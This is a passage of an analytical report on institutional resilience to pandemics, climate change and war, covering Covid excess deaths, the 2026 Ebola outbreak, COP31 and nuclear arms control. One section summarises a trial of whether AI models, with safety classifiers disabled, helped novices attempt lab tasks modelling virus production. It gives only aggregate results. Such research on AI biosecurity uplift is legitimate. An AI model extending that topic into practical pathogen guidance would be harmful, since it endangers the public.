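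Jang and colleagues attribute this remainder mainly to disrupted health care, but it also includes undiagnosed Covid deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* argues that the virus directly caused most of the unexplained deaths in the first wave, since a missed cancer check-up rarely kills anyone within a few months. The balance probably changed as hospitals filled up. The WHO thinks strain on health care caused many of the indirect deaths in 2021, while the gap after 2022 is mostly due to countries ending widespread testing.

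### Vaccines came quickly, but not to everyone

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in early January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days, began testing it on people in March and had US authorisation by December. The head of the drug industry's international federation credits the early release of the genome for part of that speed (KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'*, 2026).

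Rich countries then bought enough doses to cover their populations several times over. Vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The WHO and the World Bank set up the board in 2018 to track how ready the world is for health emergencies.

About 6 million of the excess deaths happened in 2020, so roughly three-quarters came after effective vaccines existed. By then the main obstacle to preventing deaths was no longer scientific. Faster delivery still couldn't have prevented all of the later deaths, because factories needed time to expand, new variants spread and some people refused the vaccine.

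The response to the next emergency, mpox, was worse. Vaccines that protect against this relative of smallpox already existed when it began to spread internationally in 2022, but they took about two years to reach the poor countries that needed them.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, shortly before the Covid pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared its scores with Covid death rates in major EU countries and Britain, and found that the relationship reversed over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.52 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths.

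Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. If two countries each lose 1,000 people but one records 900 of the deaths and the other 300, the first appears to have lost three times as many people. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that each extra five points on the index was associated with 10.6% more complete Covid death records, after adjusting for income.

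But poor counting can't explain everything. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates for 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, corrected for missing deaths and infections. They first adjusted for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as altitude, income and the age of the population. Age alone explained 47% of the variation in how many infected people died. They then compared the adjusted results with 28 indicators of preparedness, health care, government and society.

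The index, the WHO's own evaluations of preparedness and measures of health-care capacity had no meaningful link to infections or to the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. If the link with trust is causal, the world would have had 40% fewer infections if every country had at least matched Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least matched its trust in government.

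The 40% estimate is too uncertain to use as a target. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less inequality and corruption, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each indicator separately, so they can't tell which one affected infections. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, there is a plausible mechanism. Among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people, and people in less corrupt countries reduced their movements more.

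Across the 59 countries that Jang and colleagues studied, those with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly faded when the researchers compared rich countries only with other rich ones, and emerging economies only with each other. The index therefore seems to measure wealth and general competence more than preparation for disease, which helps explain why it sometimes seems to work. Two of its six parts did predict lower mortality in 2021: early detection, and a "risk environment" score that includes political and social conditions. These findings are also limited because the study used the 2021 edition of the index and its sample leans towards richer countries.

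### What held and what failed

Science did very well, and so did some systems that people tend to take for granted. Farms, ports and supermarkets kept working in most of the world, although hunger rose as people lost their incomes. Most governments kept paying their staff and running essential services, and no state collapsed.

Early warning failed mainly because governments didn't act on it. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March, when the virus was already spreading in their cities. Then they competed for masks and banned exports of medical supplies.

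Institutions have also been slow to learn. In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked for an independent review, which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published as *COVID-19* (2021). The member states took another four years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which they still can't bring into force.

The pandemic also weakened some of the defences that the next response will need. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board finds that Covid damaged trust in government and led to attacks on scientific institutions. Nobody knows how to rebuild trust within a year, though a country can rebuild a stockpile in that time.

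### Preparedness at the end of 2026

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by postponing its hardest question, what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens. An unfinished annex is supposed to settle this. Wealthy countries want laboratories everywhere to upload genetic data quickly to a database that any scientist can use. Poorer countries previously shared data and then had to wait for vaccines, so they want guarantees first. Some propose a database open only to users who sign a contract with the WHO.

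Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article critical of the treaty, reports that under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to about 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. It adds that the annex must still define which manufacturers count as participating. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. After another round ended without a deal in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Countries can't start ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex.

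The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. An American vaccine company could still sign a contract to supply the WHO, but the treaty wouldn't oblige the American government to let the doses leave the country. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to prevent hoarding.

Pandemic preparedness is also underfunded. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports that development aid for health has fallen to levels last seen in 2009 because governments spend after a crisis and lose interest when it fades. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concludes that investment hasn't kept pace with the risk and that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. The board's mandate ends in 2026, and it has asked for a permanent, independent successor.

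Institutions have made some progress. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* lists 12 initiatives, including a fund for poorer countries' preparations, a centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks, and a South African programme to spread mRNA vaccine technology. Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics in October. But the July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

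### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested the system since May 2026. It had killed more than 6,000 people by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more. Báo Gia Lai's *Dịch Ebola tại Congo diễn biến nghiêm trọng*, citing Reuters, reports that cases and deaths grew about twice as fast as they did in West Africa over the first six months.

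The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the best-known Ebola virus. It caused an outbreak in Congo in 2012, but 14 years later there was still no approved vaccine or treatment for it. A rare disease of poor people attracts little investment between outbreaks. Health teams began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts on 30 November, more than six months after the outbreak began, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*.

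In Congo's Ebola outbreak, health workers trace patients' contacts so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill. They are following about 82% of the contacts they have identified, but many patients were never identified as contacts. The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) quotes the head of the African Union's health agency as saying that more than 80% of new cases appear outside the contact lists. If teams follow 82% of the less than 20% who are listed, they are watching at most about one future patient in six. The agency head also calls coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure".

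The conflict in eastern Congo explains much of the trouble. Fighting has kept health teams away from some communities, crowds have attacked clinics, and late pay has led some staff to strike. Still, the UN and its partners report that they have controlled most of the early centres of the outbreak and increased the number of laboratories from two to more than two dozen, according to their joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The next six months of the response will cost almost $1.6 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*.

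The same virus did much less damage in neighbouring Uganda, which ended its outbreak in July after 20 cases. Nigeria had one patient, and all 62 of her contacts completed quarantine. The contrast suggests that ordinary public health measures still work where staff can move safely and people cooperate, although stopping a few imported cases is easier than stopping an established epidemic.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

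AI could make pandemics more likely by giving untrained people skills that only specialists used to have. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers turned off. The other half had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

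Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that many of them needed a demonstration more than an explanation.

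The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.6. AI users also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

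These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. If time horizons have doubled every four months since the trial ended in August 2025, they have grown about thirteenfold, although METR's tests measure computer work, not laboratory skill. People have also had more practice with AI, and newer systems can do longer tasks with less guidance. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

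The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than novices do because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. But it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. The trial is good evidence that chatbots weren't giving novices the skills of virologists in mid-2025, but reassurance about current models would require a new trial.

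### Can AI speed up the defence?

AI was already helping to detect outbreaks before Covid. On 31 December 2019, BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and other data for signs of disease, alerted its customers to unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Most governments then wasted more than two months. An earlier alarm would save lives only if someone had the authority and money to act on it. Governments could perhaps agree in advance what would trigger testing or travel restrictions.

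Better detection is still worthwhile, particularly where no one is monitoring for outbreaks. Jang and colleagues' results support investing in it, and AI could help small teams read genetic data or notice an unusual cluster of cases. But more analysis wouldn't solve the main problem in Congo, because software can't trace contacts in villages that health workers can't reach. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board sees promise in AI for monitoring threats, but warns that without safeguards it could weaken health security and widen the gap in access between rich and poor countries.

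Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in days, but testing it and getting it authorised took most of a year. Even instant design would have brought the vaccine forward by less than a week. AI could save more time by finding designs that work well enough for smaller trials to suffice, or by helping factories produce doses faster.

AI may help most before an outbreak, when researchers could use it to design vaccines against each family of dangerous viruses and carry out early safety trials. Someone would have to pay for vaccines that might never be needed, which rarely happens, as the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine shows. There is still little direct evidence that AI has shortened an epidemic, so its benefits for defence, like its dangers, are still largely predictions.

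### A worse pathogen

Covid was mild compared with what a pathogen could do. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by September 2021 there had been 433 infections for every 1,000 people in the world, and that 3.4 of every 1,000 infections were fatal. That comes to about 11 million deaths. A virus that spread just as widely but was ten times as deadly would have killed about 115 million people in the same 21 months. One a hundred times as deadly would have killed more than a billion, over a tenth of humanity.

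People would take more care to avoid a deadlier virus, so the real totals might be lower. But the same caution could stop essential services. During Covid, excess mortality was ten times higher among people over 85 than among younger adults, according to NDTV Profit's *World Saw 22.1 Million Excess Deaths From All Causes During Covid-19 Pandemic*. Lorry drivers, nurses and power station engineers could therefore keep working at fairly modest risk. If a disease killed one in twenty of the workers it infected, many would reasonably stay at home, and food, electricity and medical care could all fail as a result. These services held up during Covid, but that is weak evidence that they would hold up in a much worse pandemic.

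Rich, well-governed countries could probably survive a natural virus a few times as deadly as Covid, though with terrible losses. Scientists would probably produce a vaccine within a year, but poor countries would probably wait much longer for it. If the virus were ten times as deadly, the outcome would depend on how many essential workers had good protective equipment in the first weeks, and no government should assume that it could improvise that equipment. A deliberate attack could be even harder to manage, because the attackers could release a pathogen in several cities at once. Such an attack would probably still fall well short of causing extinction, but existing institutions give little reason to expect that they could contain it.

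## How well do institutions withstand climate change?

Governments have had decades of warning about climate change, compared with only weeks before Covid-19 reached their cities. They set up a scientific panel on it in 1988, signed a UN treaty in 1992 and agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C while aiming for 1.5°C. Climate change therefore tests whether institutions can act on a slow danger they see coming. It also brings sudden shocks such as floods, and institutions have become much better at keeping people alive through them than at stopping the warming.

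### How much warming to expect

The world is roughly 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), but single years can be hotter. The EU's climate monitor is virtually certain that 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, after 2024, and it measured October at 1.75°C above the pre-industrial level (Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026)). A very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, is causing part of this year's heat. The Paris goals refer to averages over decades, so two hot years don't breach them, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October that the long-term average will pass 1.5°C too.

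UNEP projects warming for this century in its annual Emissions Gap Report. The 2026 projections come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), and the earlier ones come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

| Edition | If current policies continue | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | Up to 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
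| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming was 3–3.5°C when countries signed the Paris Agreement, and the outlook has since improved by 0.2 to 0.7 degrees. But it recently worsened, because the United States left the agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards. The withdrawal also made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, because UNEP stopped counting a large pledge that the United States wasn't keeping.

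Clean energy explains much of the improvement. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar farms became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024. Solar power is spreading seven times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, according to Refresher's *Svět míří k oteplení až o 2,8 stupně*. German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy helped by creating the early market, and once panels were cheap, people bought them without needing a treaty.

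Emissions still haven't clearly peaked. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, adds that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels may fall by 0.4% in 2026, but the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the projected fall to the oil shock from the Iran conflict.

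Delay has made the 1.5°C goal harder to meet. In 2019, countries could have kept warming within about 0.1°C of it by cutting emissions 5% a year until 2030. They would now need to cut 5.7% a year until 2035 just to limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That means a 45% cut by 2035, but their pledges add up to 11–15%. To bring the temperature back down that far, people would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, roughly eight years of today's emissions, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

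### Fewer deaths, larger losses

In the 1920s and 1930s, droughts and floods killed hundreds of thousands of people in an average year, mostly in a few enormous disasters. In a 2021 atlas, the UN's World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from weather disasters in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s. The world's population nearly doubled over those four decades, so the average person's risk of dying in such a disaster fell by almost four-fifths. Over the same period, economic losses rose about sevenfold, partly because there was more property to destroy.

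A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country then built shelters, improved its forecasts and trained volunteers to warn villages by megaphone. When Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, struck in 2007, about 3,400 people died. Sidr came ashore in a less crowded area, but that can't explain a hundredfold difference. Bangladesh was still poor in 2007, so a country doesn't have to be rich to protect people from storms.

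Early warning systems have spread since then. According to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026), 136 countries reported having systems that cover several kinds of hazard in 2025, up from 56 in 2015. These figures are self-reported, and a system that exists on paper can still fail to warn people in time. In August 2026, a glacier collapse and flash floods killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal.

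Heat is a bigger problem for the optimistic account. Heatwaves, drought and wildfires caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe this year, according to preliminary estimates in Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026). Excess deaths include people who die of heat at home, most of whom disaster records miss, so this figure isn't comparable with the atlas's lower yearly average for the whole world in the 2010s. The long decline in deaths is therefore probably real for storms and floods but much less certain for heat.

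Europe has money, hospitals and forecasts that predict a heatwave days ahead, but a warning may not be enough to protect an 85-year-old in a hot top-floor flat. People can respond to a cyclone warning by going to a shelter, whereas she may need somebody to visit and take her somewhere cool. Few governments have organised such visits on the scale required.

### Who pays for adaptation

Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 for adaptation to a warmer climate, such as building sea walls or growing hardier crops, according to the UNEP figures in Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). With inflation, the figure rises to $420 billion. Public funding from rich countries came to about $30 billion in 2024. The estimate of need draws partly on the plans of governments that hope for aid and so have a reason to set their needs high, but it leaves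 out most of what private firms will need, perhaps another $260 billion a year.

Even if countries triple this funding by 2035, as they called for at the 2025 climate conference, it would cover 20–29% of the need. Developing countries' own spending would still leave more than half unmet. Loans make up 55% of current funding, and Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that about half of the lending is on commercial terms. Countries that borrow to rebuild after a flood have less to spend on preparing for the next one.

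Some of the money also goes to the wrong projects. Of 111 investments by climate funds that UNEP examined, only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale, and 21 had no direct connection with adaptation. A separate UN fund pays for damage that countries couldn't prevent. In its first round, 119 countries asked for a total of $2.8 billion, but the fund had $342 million to give.

### The climate talks of November 2026

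COP31, this year's UN climate conference, ended in Antalya on 22 November, two days late and without its main agreement. The draft accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C but didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out over a text that many developing countries were willing to accept. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (Hürriyet Daily News) cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, but the EU then objected to trade provisions. *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (Down To Earth,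 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the draft in separate talks on cutting emissions. All these accounts fit a simpler explanation, which is that the talks work by consensus, so a few governments can stop nearly 200 others.

The conference agreed on 36 agenda items, many of them procedural, but couldn't agree on the baseline for tripling adaptation funding. The target would be about $85 billion a year if the baseline were the 2024 figure of $28 billion, and $120 billion if it were the $40 billion that rich countries had promised for 2025.

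Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries pledged to work towards a world that gets 35% of its final energy from electricity by 2035, up from roughly a fifth now. Voluntary coalitions like this avoid the veto, but they leave out countries that don't want to join and can't punish members who break their pledges.

### From a failed harvest to riots

In 2010 a drought in Russia contributed to deaths in another country thousands of kilometres away. Extreme heat destroyed about a third of Russia's wheat that summer, and on 5 August Vladimir Putin announced a ban on grain exports to keep bread affordable at home. Wheat prices were already climbing, and the August average was more than 50% above June's.

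Russia had lost about 20 million tonnes, only 3% of the world's harvest. Prices rose so much because people need to eat. If a 1% rise in the price of wheat makes buyers cut back by only 0.1%, the price has to rise by about

3% / 0.1 = 30%

before consumption falls by 3%. The export ban made things worse for importers. Russia sold about 14 million tonnes less abroad than in the previous year, which was roughly a tenth of all the wheat traded between countries. Importers who feared more bans then bought early and pushed the price up further.

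Mozambique imports most of its wheat, and its currency was losing value. When the government raised the price of bread at the start of September, riots broke out in the capital, Maputo. Police fired on the crowds and at least ten people died. Within a week the government had reversed the increase and begun subsidising bread.

World food prices reached a record in February 2011, during the uprisings of the Arab Spring. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, found that unrest between 2004 and 2011 clustered in periods when a UN food price index was above a certain level. This is much weaker evidence than the events in Maputo, because there were only two such periods, Egypt subsidised bread heavily, and the protesters had many other grievances, including police brutality and corruption. Expensive food probably added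 to the anger but wasn't its main cause.

Each government has a good reason to ban food exports, because a ban protects its own voters from high prices, but together the bans push world prices higher. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices. Rich countries that hoarded Covid vaccines had the same incentive to protect their own voters.

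In response to the events of 2010, the G20 countries set up a system in 2011 for sharing data on grain stocks and harvests, so that fewer buyers would panic over rumours. They kept the right to ban exports, and India banned exports of its most widely traded rice in July 2023, partly because of poor weather. World rice prices soon reached their highest level in 15 years.

### When several harvests fail at once

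Trade protects a country from a local drought as long as harvests are good elsewhere. In *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. These four countries supply 87% of the world's maize exports. The chance is close to zero in today's climate, but rises to 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C.

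At 7% a year, the chance of at least one such failure within a decade is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, if each year is independent. Current policies lead to more than 2°C of warming, so the risk late this century could be higher. The study's forecast assumes that farmers don't adapt by growing maize bred to tolerate heat better. But it also counts only the effects of temperature. Heat can strike distant regions together because large bends in the jet stream, the fast wind that circles the hemisphere, can hold hot weather over several farming regions for weeks. Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023) found that climate models reproduce these bends well but that models underestimate the damage to crops.

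The current El Niño will soon test the system. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) forecasts that it will reach record strength by December and increase the risk of drought and heavy rain well into 2027. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the resulting drought could add nearly two percentage points to consumer price inflation in countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines, as 潘 (2026) reports in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. War can also raise food prices, and more frequent shocks leave less time to recover.

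### What AI adds and what it saves

AI needs a lot of electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected that to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. Generating the electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or roughly 0.5% of emissions from fossil fuels. So AI is a small part of the climate problem, though these estimates are from early 2025 and companies have planned many more data centres since.

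The local effects are larger because data centres cluster. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and the agency expected them to account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, by far the largest increase of any country. NDTV attributes the rise to higher electricity demand and a return to coal. Data centres caused some of that demand, but the UN figures don't show how much.

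AI is already improving weather forecasts. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre found the AI model up to 20% better on some measures, and each forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy. That summer the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers, who need to know when to plant.

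AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may do worst when the weather is unprecedented. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the leading AI models tended to underestimate record heat, cold and wind. Forecasters should therefore keep the older numerical models running, especially since a warming climate will break more records.

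The evidence for better materials is weaker. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, some of which might improve batteries or solar cells, though researchers still have to make and test each candidate. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

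Power grids offer quicker gains. Lines sag as they heat up, so operators limit how much current they carry, usually by assuming hot, still weather. With sensors and AI, operators can calculate the real limit hour by hour, which the International Energy Agency thinks could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines. The agency also estimates that using today's AI tools widely across the economy could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. This cut isn't guaranteed, because many utilities lack the data and staff to use the tools, and people may use more energy if it gets cheaper.

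## How well do institutions withstand armed conflict?

Unlike viruses and storms, armies can study a society's defences and attack the weakest one. Institutions can help by preventing war, or by keeping hospitals, markets and ministries running during one. They have become worse at preventing war, but some have kept working under attack for longer than most people expected.

### Conflicts, deaths and weapons

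Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including 76,500 civilians whom armed groups or governments deliberately attacked. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, adds that the past five years had more battle deaths than the previous 20.

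SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts deaths at 238,000, 4% fewer than in 2024, while the Uppsala data show a rise of about 30%. Sudan probably explains part of the gap, because SIPRI's source records about 18,400 deaths there, while Rustad attributes most of the 76,500 civilian killings to Sudan. Nobody can count deaths carefully in a city that a militia has just captured. Both totals also omit most people who die of hunger or untreated illness because of a war.

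World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of GDP, after rising for 11 years in a row. In January 2026 nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for use is about 130 higher than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

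### Preventing war

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In February 2022, Russia vetoed one condemning its invasion of Ukraine, and the United States could do the same over its war with Iran. Defenders of the veto say its main purpose is to stop the Council from ordering a war against a great power. The great powers haven't fought a large war against each other since Korea, though nuclear weapons are probably much of the reason.

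The evidence for peacekeeping is better. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, simulated what would have happened between 2001 and 2013 under different peacekeeping policies. They estimated that spending $200 billion, or about $15 billion a year, on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no missions. The UN's peacekeeping budget has fallen from $7.9 billion to under $5.4 billion over the past decade, and the number of peacekeepers worldwide has nearly halved.

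Arms control has weakened too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Neither side could check the other properly even before the treaty ended, but the limits still helped each predict what it would face. Now both have reason to plan for the worst and can add warheads to their existing missiles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that both countries will deploy more nuclear weapons.

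The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement set no timetable and didn't mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran.

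A three-way treaty would be hard to design even with goodwill. China has about 620 warheads, while Russia has 4,400 in its usable stockpile and the United States has 3,700. An equal limit would either let China expand about sixfold or require the other two to cut by roughly 85%. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until Russia and the United States make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi Jinping's statement left out this demand, which may be an opening. However, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on it.

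Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Such links are cheap and sometimes work. In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani commanders agreed over a hotline to stop firing after four days of fighting. But these links fail when one side won't answer. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

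### Ukraine under attack

Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that operators could turn on when needed, according to the International Energy Agency. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* reports that 17.6 gigawatts were in service before the winter of 2025–26, and that Russian strikes then left less than 10. Winter demand can reach 18 gigawatts and neighbours can supply 2, so at the worst moments Ukraine was short of more than 6 gigawatts, a third of demand.

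Ukraine's grid operators cut power to districts in turn to stop the whole grid from failing, while crews repaired what they could. By early March they had partly restored 3.5 of the more than 9 gigawatts damaged since October, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) concludes that Russia again failed to paralyse the system but weakened it badly. Parts of Kyiv lost heating as well as electricity. Petrol and diesel kept arriving because Ukraine bought them from many places.

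Ukraine's grid has absorbed damage very well but hasn't recovered from it. An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026) describes "constant degradation and patching" and expects a return to pre-war conditions to take years. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) warns that the system was still highly vulnerable to further attacks at the start of spring.

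The IEA recommends more small power sources in more places. A country would lose 3,000 megawatts if ten missiles each destroyed a 300-megawatt unit, but only 100 if each destroyed a 10-megawatt generator. Countries at peace rarely build a grid this way because small generators usually cost more per megawatt and are harder to coordinate, and a country would have to pay for the protection years before knowing whether it needed it.

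The government also kept working. Trains ran, banks opened and pensions arrived. A week before the invasion, parliament had changed the law so that officials could copy state records to servers abroad, where missiles couldn't reach them. Ukraine did postpone the presidential election due in 2024, and in November 2025 an independent agency alleged a kickback scheme of about $100 million involving the state nuclear company. The scandal was damaging, but it showed that the agency could still investigate powerful people during a war.

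Ukraine's economy shrank by 29% in 2022 and has regained only part of the loss. The country's military spending equals 40% of its GDP, which it can afford only because foreign governments pay for much of its other spending. They also supply weapons, transformers and electricity. Ukraine is good evidence that a country can function through a long war when it has rich, friendly neighbors, but weaker evidence about a war that hits those neighbors too.

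Dependence on outsiders has its own dangers. Disruption to satellite support from the American company SpaceX hampered Ukraine's drones in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

### When the state breaks apart

In Sudan the threat came from inside the state, when the army and a paramilitary force that had ruled together began fighting each other in the capital in April 2023. Ministries fled to the coast, most hospitals in the worst-affected areas stopped working, and famine followed. Ukraine's engineers could repair substations because one government controlled the territory, paid them and arranged air defence. Sudanese engineers often had no such protection, and each side had reason to starve areas held by the other.

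Parts of Sudanese society proved more resilient than the state. Neighbourhood volunteers ran clinics and more than a thousand communal kitchens, but most of the kitchens closed when American aid stopped in early 2025. Volunteers can keep people alive for a while without a government, but they can't replace a port or a national vaccine programme.

### How war spreads harm

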